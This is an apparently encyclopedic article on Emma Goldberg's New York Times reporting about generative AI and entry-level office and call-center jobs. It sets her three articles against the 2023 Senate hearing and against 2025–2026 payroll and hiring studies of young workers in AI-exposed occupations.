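# Emma Goldberg's New York Times reporting on generative AI and entry-level office jobs

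## Goldberg's beat and the first question: who protects workers?

Emma Goldberg is an American journalist who covered the future of work for the business desk of The New York Times. In 2023 and 2024 she wrote at least three articles on how generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, might affect office and call center workers. The first came out in May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. It discussed a concern that a senator had just raised with OpenAI's chief executive about who would look after people if they lost their jobs to this technology.

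The Times gave Goldberg the beat, her first reporting job at the paper, in November 2021, after two years as an assistant to its editorial board. In the announcement, printed in Roush (2021), *NY Times names Goldberg its future of work reporter*, the business editor, Ellen Pollock, wrote that Goldberg would cover "how employees approach work and its role in their lives". That brief concerned people's attitudes to their jobs rather than employment statistics. Earlier that year she had published *Life on the Line*, a book about doctors who finished their training during the pandemic, so she had already written about people starting their careers. By March 2023 her topics included how to prepare for losing a job, according to the law firm Bracewell (2023), which introduced her on its podcast. On July 17, 2024 The New York Times (2024) announced that she would leave the workplace beat to write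 features for the same desk. She later moved to the Styles section, and in Talking Biz News' *Goldberg departs NY Times biz desk for styles section*, Pollock cites a story about "call center workers doing battle with A.I." as an example of her work.

The three articles are these:

- *A.I.'s Threat to Jobs Prompts Question of Who Protects Workers* (May 2023), on the Senate hearing and the politics of job loss
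- a story about an AT&T call center worker (July 2023)
- *Will A.I. Kill Meaningless Jobs?* (August 2024), on whether dull office work is worth saving, for which Goldberg interviewed two MIT economists, as Daniel (2024), in *Will AI kill meaningless jobs?*, noted on the university's site

Goldberg may well have written other articles on the subject. None of these three centers on data about graduate hiring, which other Times reporters covered.

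### How software can cost people jobs

If a firm with ten analysts buys software that can do a fifth of their work, it can get by with eight. It could dismiss two people, or it could wait until two leave for a better job or retirement and not replace them. Either way, the firm has eight analysts a year later.

The first firm has displaced two people, who lost their jobs and the salaries they were living on because software now does the work. They can probably claim unemployment benefits, and if the firm gives AI as its reason, they may be included in a count of AI layoffs. The second firm has only slowed its hiring, so nobody on its staff has lost anything. Two people who would have been hired lose out instead, but nobody knows who they are, including the two themselves. If the firm usually fills its vacancies from universities, they are probably new graduates. They get no severance pay,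 normally can't claim benefits that depend on past earnings, and aren't included in any layoff count.

To understand what AI is doing to jobs, researchers have to distinguish between these two firms, which is hard to do with the most common figures. Layoff counts miss the second firm entirely, while headcounts reflect the changes at both firms but don't show how they differ. Researchers need records of who joined and who left, or at least employees' ages, to tell the firms apart.

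Much of the research starts with AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or assist with. One way to calculate it is to list an occupation's tasks and estimate the share that AI affects. In *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Kinder, de Souza Briggs and colleagues (2024) estimated that more than 30 percent of all workers could see at least half of their occupation's tasks disrupted. This figure describes the tasks in people's jobs and doesn't predict how employers will respond. People confuse the two often enough that researchers have had to explain the difference. Five Microsoft researchers wrote *Applicability vs. job displacement*, listed in Microsoft's *News & features*, after their paper on which occupations might find chatbots useful set off a public discussion.

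An exposure score can also lump together automation, where AI does a task in the worker's place, and augmentation, where it helps the worker do the task. Software that compiles a firm's monthly sales summary and sends it out is an example of automation, while an analyst writing the summary with the software's help is an example of augmentation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) use this distinction to sort occupations in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, their study of American payrolls.

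Software that augments workers rather than automating their tasks can still reduce the number of jobs. Suppose it makes each analyst 25 percent faster, so that eight analysts can do the work of ten (8 × 1.25 = 10). If the firm has no more analysis to do than last year, it needs two fewer analysts, even though the software hasn't taken over any tasks. If faster analysis is also cheaper and clients order 25 percent more of it, the firm keeps all ten. The outcome depends on how much more analysis clients want at the new price, which an exposure score doesn't measure.

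### The May 2023 article

Goldberg's article came out the week after the Senate hearing of May 16, 2023. It opens with testimony from October 1955, when W. P. Kennedy, president of the Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen, told Congress of "uneasiness among our workers" about new technology. "Will it bring increasing unemployment rather than economic security?" Kennedy asked, in the passage that the news site OODA Loop reprinted. Goldberg's point was that Congress had in effect heard the same question at the 2023 hearing.

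The parallel holds for the fear, but less well for who testified. The 1955 hearings, recorded in the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), heard from a wide range of people. Besides Kennedy, a congressional report of the same title lists the Secretary of Labor, the presidents of Sylvania Electric and Studebaker-Packard, the union leader Walter Reuther and the research director of the chemical workers' union. The 2023 hearing had three witnesses, none of whom spoke for a union: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing current AI. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes a letter from a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, but at the hearing itself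 it was a senator who voiced the fear on workers' behalf.

That senator was Richard Blumenthal, Democrat of Connecticut, who chaired the session. It was about rules for AI in general, and Blumenthal began by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Goldberg described job displacement as one of the lawmakers' "most emphatic concerns". That clearly fits Blumenthal, who said in his opening remarks that perhaps his biggest nightmare was a new industrial revolution and "the displacement of millions of workers". The other two senators who made full opening statements, Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin, did not mention jobs. Hawley's first questions were about elections and advertising.

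The exchange that Goldberg quoted came in the first round of questions. Blumenthal read out an old line of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. This is a strange reading of a sentence about survival, and Altman did not correct it. Blumenthal said the effect on jobs was his own biggest long-term nightmare, then asked Altman what his was and whether he shared the concern.

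In the article's opening, Altman replies immediately that there will be an impact on jobs and that dealing with it will take a partnership between industry and government, "but mostly action by government". But he said this near the end of a longer and much more optimistic answer. He began by saying that he expected a significant impact, though its nature was very hard to predict. He described GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, as a tool that was good at "doing tasks, not jobs". He said it would automate some jobs away entirely and create new ones that would be much better. Immediately after the sentence about government, he added that he was very optimistic about how great the jobs of the future would be.

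Marcus remarked a few minutes later that Altman had never named his worst fear, and said he doubted it was employment. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond, and Altman said his worst fears were that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. Someone who reads only the question and answer at the top of the article could easily conclude, wrongly, that Altman's worst fear was job losses.

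Versions of the remark about tasks have been a standard reassurance ever since. The remark is true of the firm with ten analysts, because software that takes over a fifth of everybody's tasks does nobody's whole job, but the firm still has only enough work left for eight.

### What protection the witnesses had in mind

Altman's answer to the question in Goldberg's headline was government, but he did not say what government should do for workers. His concrete proposals at the hearing concerned AI companies. He suggested that the United States might require licenses and tests for models above some threshold of capability. Such rules could keep a dangerous model off the market, but they would not protect an analyst's job, because a model can pass every test and still do a fifth of the analyst's work.

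Blumenthal was a little more specific. He said a new industrial revolution might require skill training and relocation, and he wanted AI companies to be liable for harm they cause. He also favored restricting or even banning AI in some decisions that affect people's livelihoods. Such a rule would presumably cover software that picks whom to hire or fire, but it would not cover a manager who decides that eight people can handle the workload.

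Montgomery emphasized training. She said IBM expected AI to change every job, transforming many, creating some new ones and causing others to "transition away". As evidence that companies could help, she cited SkillsBuild, an IBM teaching platform with 7 million learners and more than 1,000 courses, and a pledge to train 30 million people by 2030. She gave enrollment figures but did not say how many learners had found work through the platform, which would better show whether it helped.

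Marcus agreed with the other two witnesses that new technologies had always brought new professions, but he expected this time to be different. He thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, would replace a large fraction of human jobs in the long run. He said nobody knew whether that would take ten years or a hundred, and guessed fifty. If he is right, training will help only temporarily, because there will eventually be too few jobs to train people for.

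Almost all of this was about displacement, since training and relocation help people who had a job and lost it. Montgomery came closest to addressing people looking for their first job when she mentioned preparing "the workforce of tomorrow" and hiring people for their skills, but she did not raise the possibility that those first jobs might not be available. Goldberg's opening also asks about workers whose jobs AI might transform "or even" eliminate, which leaves out graduates who never receive an offer. With hindsight this is the largest gap in the discussion, though it would be harsh to blame Goldberg for it when three expert witnesses and the senator questioning them did not address it either.

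Goldberg was reporting a fear about the future, so it would also be a mistake to judge the article as a forecast. In May 2023 she had no employment data for or against that fear, because ChatGPT was too new. Nobody at the hearing cited a figure for jobs lost to generative AI, and Altman and Marcus both said outright that they could not tell what was coming or when.

### Later answers to the same question

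Altman's enthusiasm for government action did not last, at least when it came to his own industry. On May 8, 2025, he appeared before another Senate committee with executives from Microsoft and the chip and computing companies AMD and CoreWeave. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that the four urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach to AI, and called this a notable shift for leaders such as Altman. One can oppose regulating AI companies and still want public help for people who lose their jobs. But OpenAI's *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025), published that September, announced certifications in AI skills and a platform to support workers and employers, an approach much closer to Montgomery's 2023 answer than to Altman's.

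By 2026 Altman was also less worried about the problem itself. According to Newport's *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*, he said at a conference in Australia that he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a "jobs apocalypse". He has an obvious interest in people believing this, so the remark deserves about as much weight as his optimism in 2023, and less than payroll records.

Brookings wrote in 2026 that the public was anxious about AI and jobs and that no level of government appeared to have a plan. It found more promise in policies emerging in the states, including rules that keep a human involved when a process is automated and a "right to retraining". Depending on how a state writes it, such a right could help the two analysts the first firm dismissed, but the two the second firm never hired have no employer to claim it from.

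## The call center worker and the "meaningless jobs", 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, Goldberg wrote about Ylonda Sherrod, who answered customers' calls for AT&T in Mississippi and was already working with AI. Sherrod was one of roughly 3 million Americans in call center jobs. "When automation swallows up jobs, it often comes for customer service roles first," Goldberg wrote.

### An AT&T representative and her software

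AT&T's software transcribed each call, so representatives no longer had to type up notes afterward, and it suggested what to say during the call. The transcription had trouble with Southern accents, a serious weakness in Mississippi, and the transcripts were full of mistakes. Sherrod wondered whether each call she handled was helping to train her replacement.

AT&T replied that it used AI to assist its employees and would always need people for "complex customer situations". This may well be true, but it only means that AT&T will keep some representatives, and Sherrod was worried about how many. As with the ten analysts, software that saves everyone some time can leave a firm needing fewer people.

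Sherrod had already made her complaint in Washington in May 2023, at a White House listening session on the software that employers use to monitor and manage their staff. Her union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), published her remarks in *AT&T Mobility Worker Discusses Impact of AI with White House Staff*. "Us workers are basically training our replacements," she said. She added that she knew AI could not replace her job, but that this "doesn't mean that companies won't try to do that anyway". So she partly feared that managers would overestimate the software.

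That had just happened at the National Eating Disorders Association. In *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, a statement to senators on behalf of the same union, Salaam described how the association replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot four days after their vote to unionize became official. The association soon had to shut the chatbot down because it gave inappropriate answers.

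Sherrod had been with AT&T for 17 years and was vice president of her union local. CWA pointed out that she could speak freely because her contract prevents AT&T from firing workers without cause. But such a contract doesn't oblige the company to hire a replacement when a worker leaves.

Many other call center workers shared her fear. Goldberg cited an early 2023 survey in which two-thirds of call center workers thought it somewhat or very likely that automation would lead to layoffs within two years. A year later, Burleigh (2024) reported in *Amazon customer service workers are scared AI will replace them* that Amazon workers had the same worry about training a replacement. These workers could be wrong about what their employers will do.

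Workers know the software more directly, and their opinions of it differ a good deal. Carrier Management (2025) quoted a 29-year-old agent in Athens who was glad to stop writing notes and said AI had taken the "robot out of us". Salaam reported on a survey of nearly 3,000 call center workers in the union, which the union ran with Cornell and McMaster universities. Most respondents said that automated feedback on their calls made them more stressed, and some members complained that the systems missed certain pronunciations, as Sherrod's did, or recommended solutions that broke company rules. But tools that helped agents look up information or learn the job improved job satisfaction.

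### What an AI assistant did for beginners

The best early measurement of this kind of software came from another company, a large American firm that sells business software. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,179 of its customer support agents. (Erik Brynjolfsson later co-wrote the study of American payrolls.) The firm introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the three economists could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it.

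The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT and far weaker than anything a call center would buy today. It followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could edit or ignore. Agents and customers typed to each other, so accents didn't affect their conversations.

With the assistant, agents resolved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while the most experienced hardly improved at all. When Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) published the paper in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the sample was 5,172 agents and the average gain was 15 percent. In a November 2024 draft with the same headline results, the gain for less skilled and less experienced agents is 30 percent. The revisions don't change the conclusion.

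Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The economists think this is because the software had learned from past conversations what the best agents say, and passed it on to everyone else. The best agents, who already knew what to say, became slightly faster with the assistant, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

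Beginners also seem to have learned from the software. When it broke down, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before it arrived. Newer workers became less likely to quit, and customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often.

This looks much like what Sherrod feared. The system used skilled agents' work to make beginners nearly as good as those agents, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that top workers generally receive no pay for this contribution. A representative with 17 years' experience would probably gain the least from such a system, despite having the most to contribute to it.

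### Will employers hire more beginners?

Such a tool might help people looking for a first job. A beginner who becomes useful in two months instead of six is cheaper to take on, so a firm might hire beginners for jobs it used to give to experienced workers. It might also open a call center in a town where nobody has done the work before.

But the tool also lets fewer people handle the same number of problems, and quicker help doesn't make customers' phones break more often. Take a call center with 100 agents that replaces the 40 who leave each year. If everyone becomes 15 percent more productive and the number of calls stays the same, the center needs only 87 agents (100 ÷ 1.15). It then hires 27 people that year instead of 40, which cuts openings by about a third without dismissing anyone.

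When beginners are happier, fewer of them quit, which leaves even fewer openings for applicants. If only 35 agents leave that year, the center hires just 22.

A better system might also answer customers by itself, presumably starting with the easy questions that beginners learn on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues recognized that firms might respond either by hiring more novices or by developing AI that replaces them. They had no data on wages, the firm's overall demand for labor or the skills of the people it hired, so they could not determine which effect is larger.

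Gartner (2026), a research company, has since surveyed 321 customer service and support leaders. It found that 31 percent had made frontline layoffs because of AI or planned to by the first quarter of 2027, and that 85 percent were expanding agents' responsibilities. Gartner presented this as reassuring. But Outsource Accelerator, a trade news site, reported from the same survey that half of the leaders had paused hiring or planned to within 18 months, and that 84 percent were changing the skills or experience they required of new agents. These figures count managers rather than jobs, and some of the plans may not be carried out. Still, more managers had paused hiring or planned to than had made or planned layoffs. A hiring pause would leave someone like Sherrod in her job but shut out new applicants.

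### The case against dull jobs

In August 2024, in *Will A.I. Kill Meaningless Jobs?*, Goldberg instead asked why a job should be kept if workers find it dispiriting and it adds nothing to society.

The idea comes from David Graeber, an anthropologist who published an essay on "bullshit jobs" in 2013 and later expanded it into a book. The economist John Maynard Keynes had predicted in 1930 that people would one day work 15 hours a week. Graeber argued that this never happened because society had invented millions of jobs so useless that even the people doing them could not justify their existence. Goldberg described three of his types: "flunkies", who make important people look important; "goons", whom companies hire because their competitors have them; and "box tickers", a category she admitted was subjective.

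To show how common such jobs are, Goldberg cited two Dutch economists for the finding that a quarter of workers in rich countries see their jobs as potentially pointless. Dur and van Lent's *Socially Useless Jobs* used a 2015 survey that asked more than 27,000 workers whether they agreed with the statement "My job is useful to society." The word "potentially" is important because the quarter combines the 8 percent who disagreed with the 17 percent who neither agreed nor disagreed. The 37 countries surveyed were also not all rich, since they included India and Mexico. Dur and van Lent's *Corrigendum* (2019) fixed coding errors that affected earlier years but did not change the 2015 figures.

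These data only partly support Graeber's theory. Managers were no more likely than other workers to call their jobs useless. Sales and marketing professionals were much more likely than average to do so, but so were assemblers and machine operators, who presumably make products that people want.

The survey also bears on whether people would be glad to lose such jobs, since half of those who considered their job useless did not think it important to have a useful one. About 4 percent of all workers had a job they considered useless and did think it important to have a useful one. They were clearly less satisfied than others, by about as much as people without job security were. If they lose a secure, useless job to AI and move to a useful but insecure one, they may end up no happier.

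### What had already happened

Few of the article's claims about AI describe something that had already happened. Its opening example does not involve AI. Brad Wang, a software engineer, spent 15 months at Google on a project that his superiors kept going though they never expected to release it. At Facebook, he worked for over a year on a product that its main customer called unhelpful. Wang compared this to "baking a pie that's going right into the trash can".

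Wang thought that much of this work could be automated. But as far as he could tell, its only function was to get his bosses promoted, and managers who want a project for that reason will still want one when software writes the code. Wang himself predicted that engineers would become more creative about seeking promotions. His story is good evidence that pointless work exists in well-paid jobs, but it doesn't strongly support the idea that AI will get rid of it.

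Kelly Eden is the only person named in the article who had lost work to generative AI. Eden, a 45-year-old writer, supplemented her magazine income by drafting emails for businesspeople. The owner of a chocolate company paid her 50 cents a word, or $100 for a 200-word email, until he called to say that he would use ChatGPT instead. A count of layoffs would miss this displacement because Eden was not his employee. Her case also goes against the hopeful side of Goldberg's question, because the emails may not have been meaningful work, but they helped pay for the writing she cared about.

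Goldberg also mentioned AT&T's call centers again, as an example of AI at work in a field where staff feel they are training their replacements. She did so right after describing telemarketing as a "goon" job, which is unfair to people like Sherrod, who took calls from customers who needed something rather than calling people who mostly didn't want to hear from her.

### What people expected to happen

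The largest number in the article is a Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could eventually automate work equal to 300 million full-time jobs worldwide. The forecast adds up parts of jobs, so it doesn't mean that 300 million people will be out of work. For example, a fifth of the work in 1.5 billion jobs would come to 300 million.

David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, expected automated work to need "AI babysitters", people who check what the software produces and catch anything it makes up. He thought this could go well where the work divides neatly, as in radiology, where AI might read the routine scans while people handle the unusual ones. In many other cases, he said, people would be "bored silly" skimming piles of text for errors.

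The sociologist Allison Pugh feared that the new jobs would be even more meaningless than the old ones. She gave the example of grocery clerks, who used to chat with customers but, in stores with self-checkout, now mostly deal with those who are annoyed with the machine. In the customer support study, by contrast, customers became more polite, perhaps because the agents still handled whole conversations, with help, while the clerks were left with only the transactions that had gone wrong.

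Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, was more optimistic. He described a cycle in which workers first insist that a robot cannot do their job, then admit that it can, and then feel relieved to be rid of work "no human was meant to do". They end up with a better job and are glad that no robot can do it. In support, Goldberg noted that personal computers eliminated about 3.5 million jobs and then created an enormous industry. This is a good reason to expect new jobs overall if AI follows the same pattern, which Gary Marcus had doubted at the Senate hearing. It is less comforting for any particular person, because Kelly's cycle leaves out how the worker finds the new job, which is the difficult part for someone like Eden.

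### Dull jobs as a way into office work

Only a few sentences of the article bear most closely on entry-level jobs. Goldberg wrote that many of the supposedly meaningless jobs AI could take over have given people who need opportunities and training a way into white-collar fields. She named paralegals, secretaries and assistants, and called such jobs "accelerants for class mobility". She added that economists worried the replacement jobs would pay less and offer fewer chances to move up. Simon Johnson, another MIT economist, said we should be concerned about eliminating these jobs even if Graeber was right about them, and called it "the hollowing out of the middle class".

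Johnson and Graeber could agree on every fact about a secretary's day and still disagree about whether the job should exist. Graeber was judging the work, while Johnson cared about what the job does for the person who has it. Employment data can't settle this difference in values. Kelly also made a value judgment when he called the "identity crisis" that AI is causing a good thing.

But Johnson's position also depends on the factual claim that these jobs lead to more senior ones. On this view, a junior employee does the week's filing and, over a few years, learns how the office works. A firm that replaces an assistant with software still gets the filing done and saves the salary immediately, but it loses a future office manager. It may not count this as a loss if it plans to hire experienced people from its competitors, although that stops working once the competitors do the same.

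Goldberg gave no figures on how many assistants move up, and other evidence is patchy. The blog MishTalk quotes a news report on back-office workers in Phoenix. The report says such jobs were often easy to get, needed little training, generally paid better than retail or fast food and offered better chances to advance. It adds that about 16.5 million Americans work in office and administrative support, down from around 18 million at the end of 2019. It also notes that companies have been moving this work abroad for decades, so AI can't be responsible for all of the decline.

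An AT&T recruiting page describes the company's call center roles as some of "the best launching pads" for a career. Salaam did start as a call center representative and became secretary-treasurer of a national union, but Sherrod was still a representative after 17 years at AT&T. For her, the job's value was its pay and protections, which Johnson's worry about the middle class also covers.

Dur and van Lent provide a more systematic hint, having found that older workers were much less likely than younger ones to call their jobs useless. They suggest that young people may try several jobs before finding a meaningful one, which would fit the idea that dull jobs are a stage people pass through. They also suggest that older people in useless jobs may retire early, and the survey can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

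The passage is also only partly about graduates. Many secretaries and assistants have no bachelor's degree, and these jobs matter most as a way into office work for people without one. A junior analyst with a degree is in a similar position, though, because the employer pays partly for routine work and partly for what the analyst will be able to do later. In August 2024, a drop in hiring for either group was still a warning, and Goldberg did not report that it had begun.

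Autor's prediction about babysitters makes the warning more serious. To find the mistakes in a legal review written by AI, a person has to know what a good review looks like, and people have usually learned that by writing reviews themselves. Support agents kept some of their gains during outages, which suggests that beginners can learn while using AI. But those agents still answered the customers themselves and could reject the AI's suggestions, so they got much more practice than a beginner who only checks finished work.

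## What payroll and hiring data showed in 2025 and 2026

On May 30, 2025, nine months after Goldberg's article on meaningless jobs, the Times published *For Some Recent Graduates, the A.I. Job Apocalypse May Already Be Here* by its technology columnist Kevin Roose. Roose reported that AI was already making it harder for graduates to find work. He wrote that whole industries were "rapidly phasing out" entry-level jobs in favor of AI, a much stronger claim than any in Goldberg's three articles.

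### Two Times reports on graduates

Roose's article relied on a few statistics and many interviews. Unemployment had reached an unusually high 5.8 percent among recent graduates, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York defines as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. The bank had warned that their situation had "deteriorated noticeably". The research firm Oxford Economics had found that much of the unemployment was in technical fields such as finance and computer science, where AI had made faster gains, and saw "signs" that AI was displacing entry-level positions at higher rates.

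The unemployment rate can't show whether the firm was right, because it doesn't measure why people are out of work. Computer science graduates would also struggle if big technology companies were simply hiring less, which Roose listed as a likely cause.

Roose was convinced by what people had told him that the statistics were only "the tip of the iceberg." One technology executive had stopped hiring engineers below a level that usually takes three to seven years to reach, because AI coding tools could do the simpler work. Another said a single data scientist at his startup did the kinds of tasks that took a team of 75 at his previous company. Employers were telling Molly Kinder, who had worked on the Brookings exposure estimates, that they no longer needed marketing analysts, finance analysts or research assistants.

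The first executive had slowed hiring, and the second was comparing two different companies. Neither described dismissing anyone. Roose acknowledged that such anecdotes "don't add up to mass joblessness". He also mentioned Klarna, a Swedish payments company that announced it was replacing customer service agents with chatbots, then resumed hiring people after customers complained.

On March 24, 2026, the Times published Sydney Ember's *Young Graduates Face the Grimmest Job Market in Years*. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 percent at the end of 2025, against 4.2 percent for all workers. More than 40 percent of the graduates who had jobs were underemployed, meaning their jobs don't usually require a degree. That was the highest share since 2020. One graduate, Erin Torres, had applied for almost 200 jobs in two months and had four interviews.

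Ember used nearly the same unemployment rate as Roose but wrote that there was little evidence that AI was the main cause, "at least not yet". Many economists instead blamed a "low hire, low fire" labor market, in which companies hire and fire few people.

### Payroll records by age and occupation

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford first released in August 2025, is the best-known study of whether AI plays a part. It uses data from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms with records for every month since January 2021.

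The November 2025 version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper used data on 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month. The government's monthly household survey reached at most 51,000 employed people of all ages, too few to track young people in specific occupations reliably.

The economists sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. They mainly used scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, based on GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible individual tasks were to AI. The least exposed group includes cleaners, plumbers and home health aides. The most exposed group includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and chief executives. It also includes paralegals and several kinds of secretary, so it covers much of what Goldberg called "accelerants for class mobility".

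### What a gap of 19 percent means

The current version came out in August 2026, with data up to June. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarized it in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They reported that since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three.

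Suppose there were 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed jobs in November 2022. By June 2026 there were 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the less exposed ones. Exposed employment was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as less exposed employment (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81).

Employers could have produced this 19 percent gap without dismissing anyone. Of the 21 missing jobs (110 − 89), 10 are growth that never happened. The other 11 are a fall in headcount, but nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so the 89 are almost all different people from the original 100. Employers have to keep hiring young people to hold the group at 100, and the group shrinks if they hire fewer.

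The size of the gap also depends on the comparison group. If employment in less exposed jobs had stayed at 100, the gap would be 11 percent. A boom in hiring young plumbers would widen the gap even if office employment stayed the same.

Exposed jobs made up about 57 percent of young employment at the start, so growth in other jobs nearly offset their decline, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent. Employment grew in every older age group. Among workers aged 35 to 49, it rose by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Across all ages, even the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. The economists found no evidence of widespread job displacement.

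### Why the headline figure changed

The headline figure has risen with each version, but the three numbers don't measure the same thing.

| Version | Data up to | Headline figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Controls for firm-level shocks |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Controls for firm-level shocks |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Simple gap, no controls |

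The economists controlled for firm-wide hiring cuts by comparing young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month. Software companies employ many young people in exposed jobs, so if those companies had a bad year and cut hiring of every kind, exposed employment would fall faster than the rest even if nobody used AI. With the control, a firm that cuts its young programmers and its young warehouse staff by 10 percent each doesn't add to the estimated decline, but a firm that cuts only the programmers does.

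The simple gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so measured the same way, it has grown by four percentage points in about a year, not the six that the headlines suggest.

The estimate with firm-level controls has become less certain. For the 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they matched ADP's job titles to exposure scores and filled in some missing occupations. When they repeated the August 2025 test on the new data, the decline for the most exposed group was about half as large as before and statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the second most exposed group, the decline persisted, at roughly 12 percent. With looser rules about which firms to include, both groups show a clear decline, of about 7 and 11 percent. Employment of young people in exposed jobs has probably declined within firms too, but by less than 19 percent.

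The results also depend on which employers use ADP. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell behind that in the least exposed group by 13 percentage points in the ADP sample. The gap was only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and could be due to chance. In professional services, information and finance, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the disagreement is in education, health care and public administration. The ADP figures are therefore more believable for typical office industries than for the whole economy.

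The gap persists when the economists account for interest rates and remote work, but shrinks when they account for education. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

### Customer service, and two ways of using AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, in data up to September 2025, that the number of customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 fell considerably after 2022 while the number in older age groups kept growing. The number of young software developers had fallen nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022. Among health aides, whose work has little exposure to AI, employment grew faster for young workers than for older ones.

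Someone with Sherrod's 17 years of experience is therefore in the part of the customer service workforce that has grown. The earlier experiment with an AI assistant did not show whether employers would hire more beginners once software made beginners better at the job. In this sample, employers have hired fewer, whatever the reason.

One possible reason is that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on it. But most of those occupations require a degree, and the pattern is no longer statistically significant once the economists account for education.

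They found clearer evidence when they separated automation from augmentation, using Anthropic's data on whether people had its chatbot, Claude, do a task for them or help them with it. Accountants and receptionists are among the occupations with the most automation, and registered nurses among those with the most augmentation.

Employment of young workers fell in the occupations with the most automation but not in those with the most augmentation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations one standard deviation apart in automation, a fairly typical difference, and found that employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in the more automated one. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those in their forties, whose employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more augmentation.

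This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, since a general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously match the way people use a chatbot. The evidence is still indirect, because Claude is only one product and its users may not resemble the employers in the sample. Augmentation could also eliminate jobs, as with the analysts whom software made 25 percent faster, but the study found little sign of that.

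### Fewer hires or more departures

ADP's records track individual workers, so the economists could check how the exposed group shrank. They counted a hire when a worker who hadn't been at a firm the month before appeared in its records, and a departure when a worker no longer appeared there.

Hiring and departure rates have both fallen since 2022 for workers of all ages. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Widespread displacement should have raised departures in the most exposed occupations. The difference between the two groups came from hiring. Most of these employers therefore resemble the firm that waited for two of its ten analysts to leave and didn't replace them.

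Lindsay Ellis, a Wall Street Journal reporter, had heard much the same from employers. On WNYC's *A Tough Job Market For Young Grads*, she said they were asking whether they had to fill a vacancy in back-office finance or whether the remaining team could do the same work with AI. She said they weren't planning to replace a whole category of workers with technology.

The departure figures don't rule out displacement. They combine resignations with dismissals, so a drop in resignations could hide a modest rise in dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research in California by Hyman and colleagues, who found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

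Weak hiring alone is not evidence of an AI effect, either. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes employers hiring less and workers staying in their jobs across industries. The institute takes this as a sign that AI is not the cause, but this broad slowdown does not explain why hiring of young people fell further in jobs exposed to AI.

Starting base pay for young workers who do get hired shows no obvious relationship with AI exposure, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

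### Firms that adopted generative AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't check directly whether the employers that cut hiring were using AI, because ADP's data don't identify the firms. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Harvard researchers Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) approached the question from the employers' side by combining LinkedIn résumés with job advertisements for 281,111 American firms. The paper's current version, from May 2026, covers about 65 million workers from 2015 to early 2025.

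The researchers counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one advertisement for a "GenAI integrator", their term for someone hired to put generative AI into a firm's operations. To find these advertisements, they searched almost 199 million for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", then used a language model to read the roughly 603,000 matches and pick out about 132,000 for integrator roles. This method gave 10,433 adopters. They are much larger than average, so they make up less than 4 percent of the firms but about 16 percent of employment.

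This method misses firms whose employees use ChatGPT but which hired no one to set it up. Some of the "non-adopters" are therefore using AI too, which probably makes the measured difference too small. As a check, Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at how workers described their own jobs on LinkedIn. After ChatGPT's release, mentions of generative AI rose much faster at the adopters than at the other firms.

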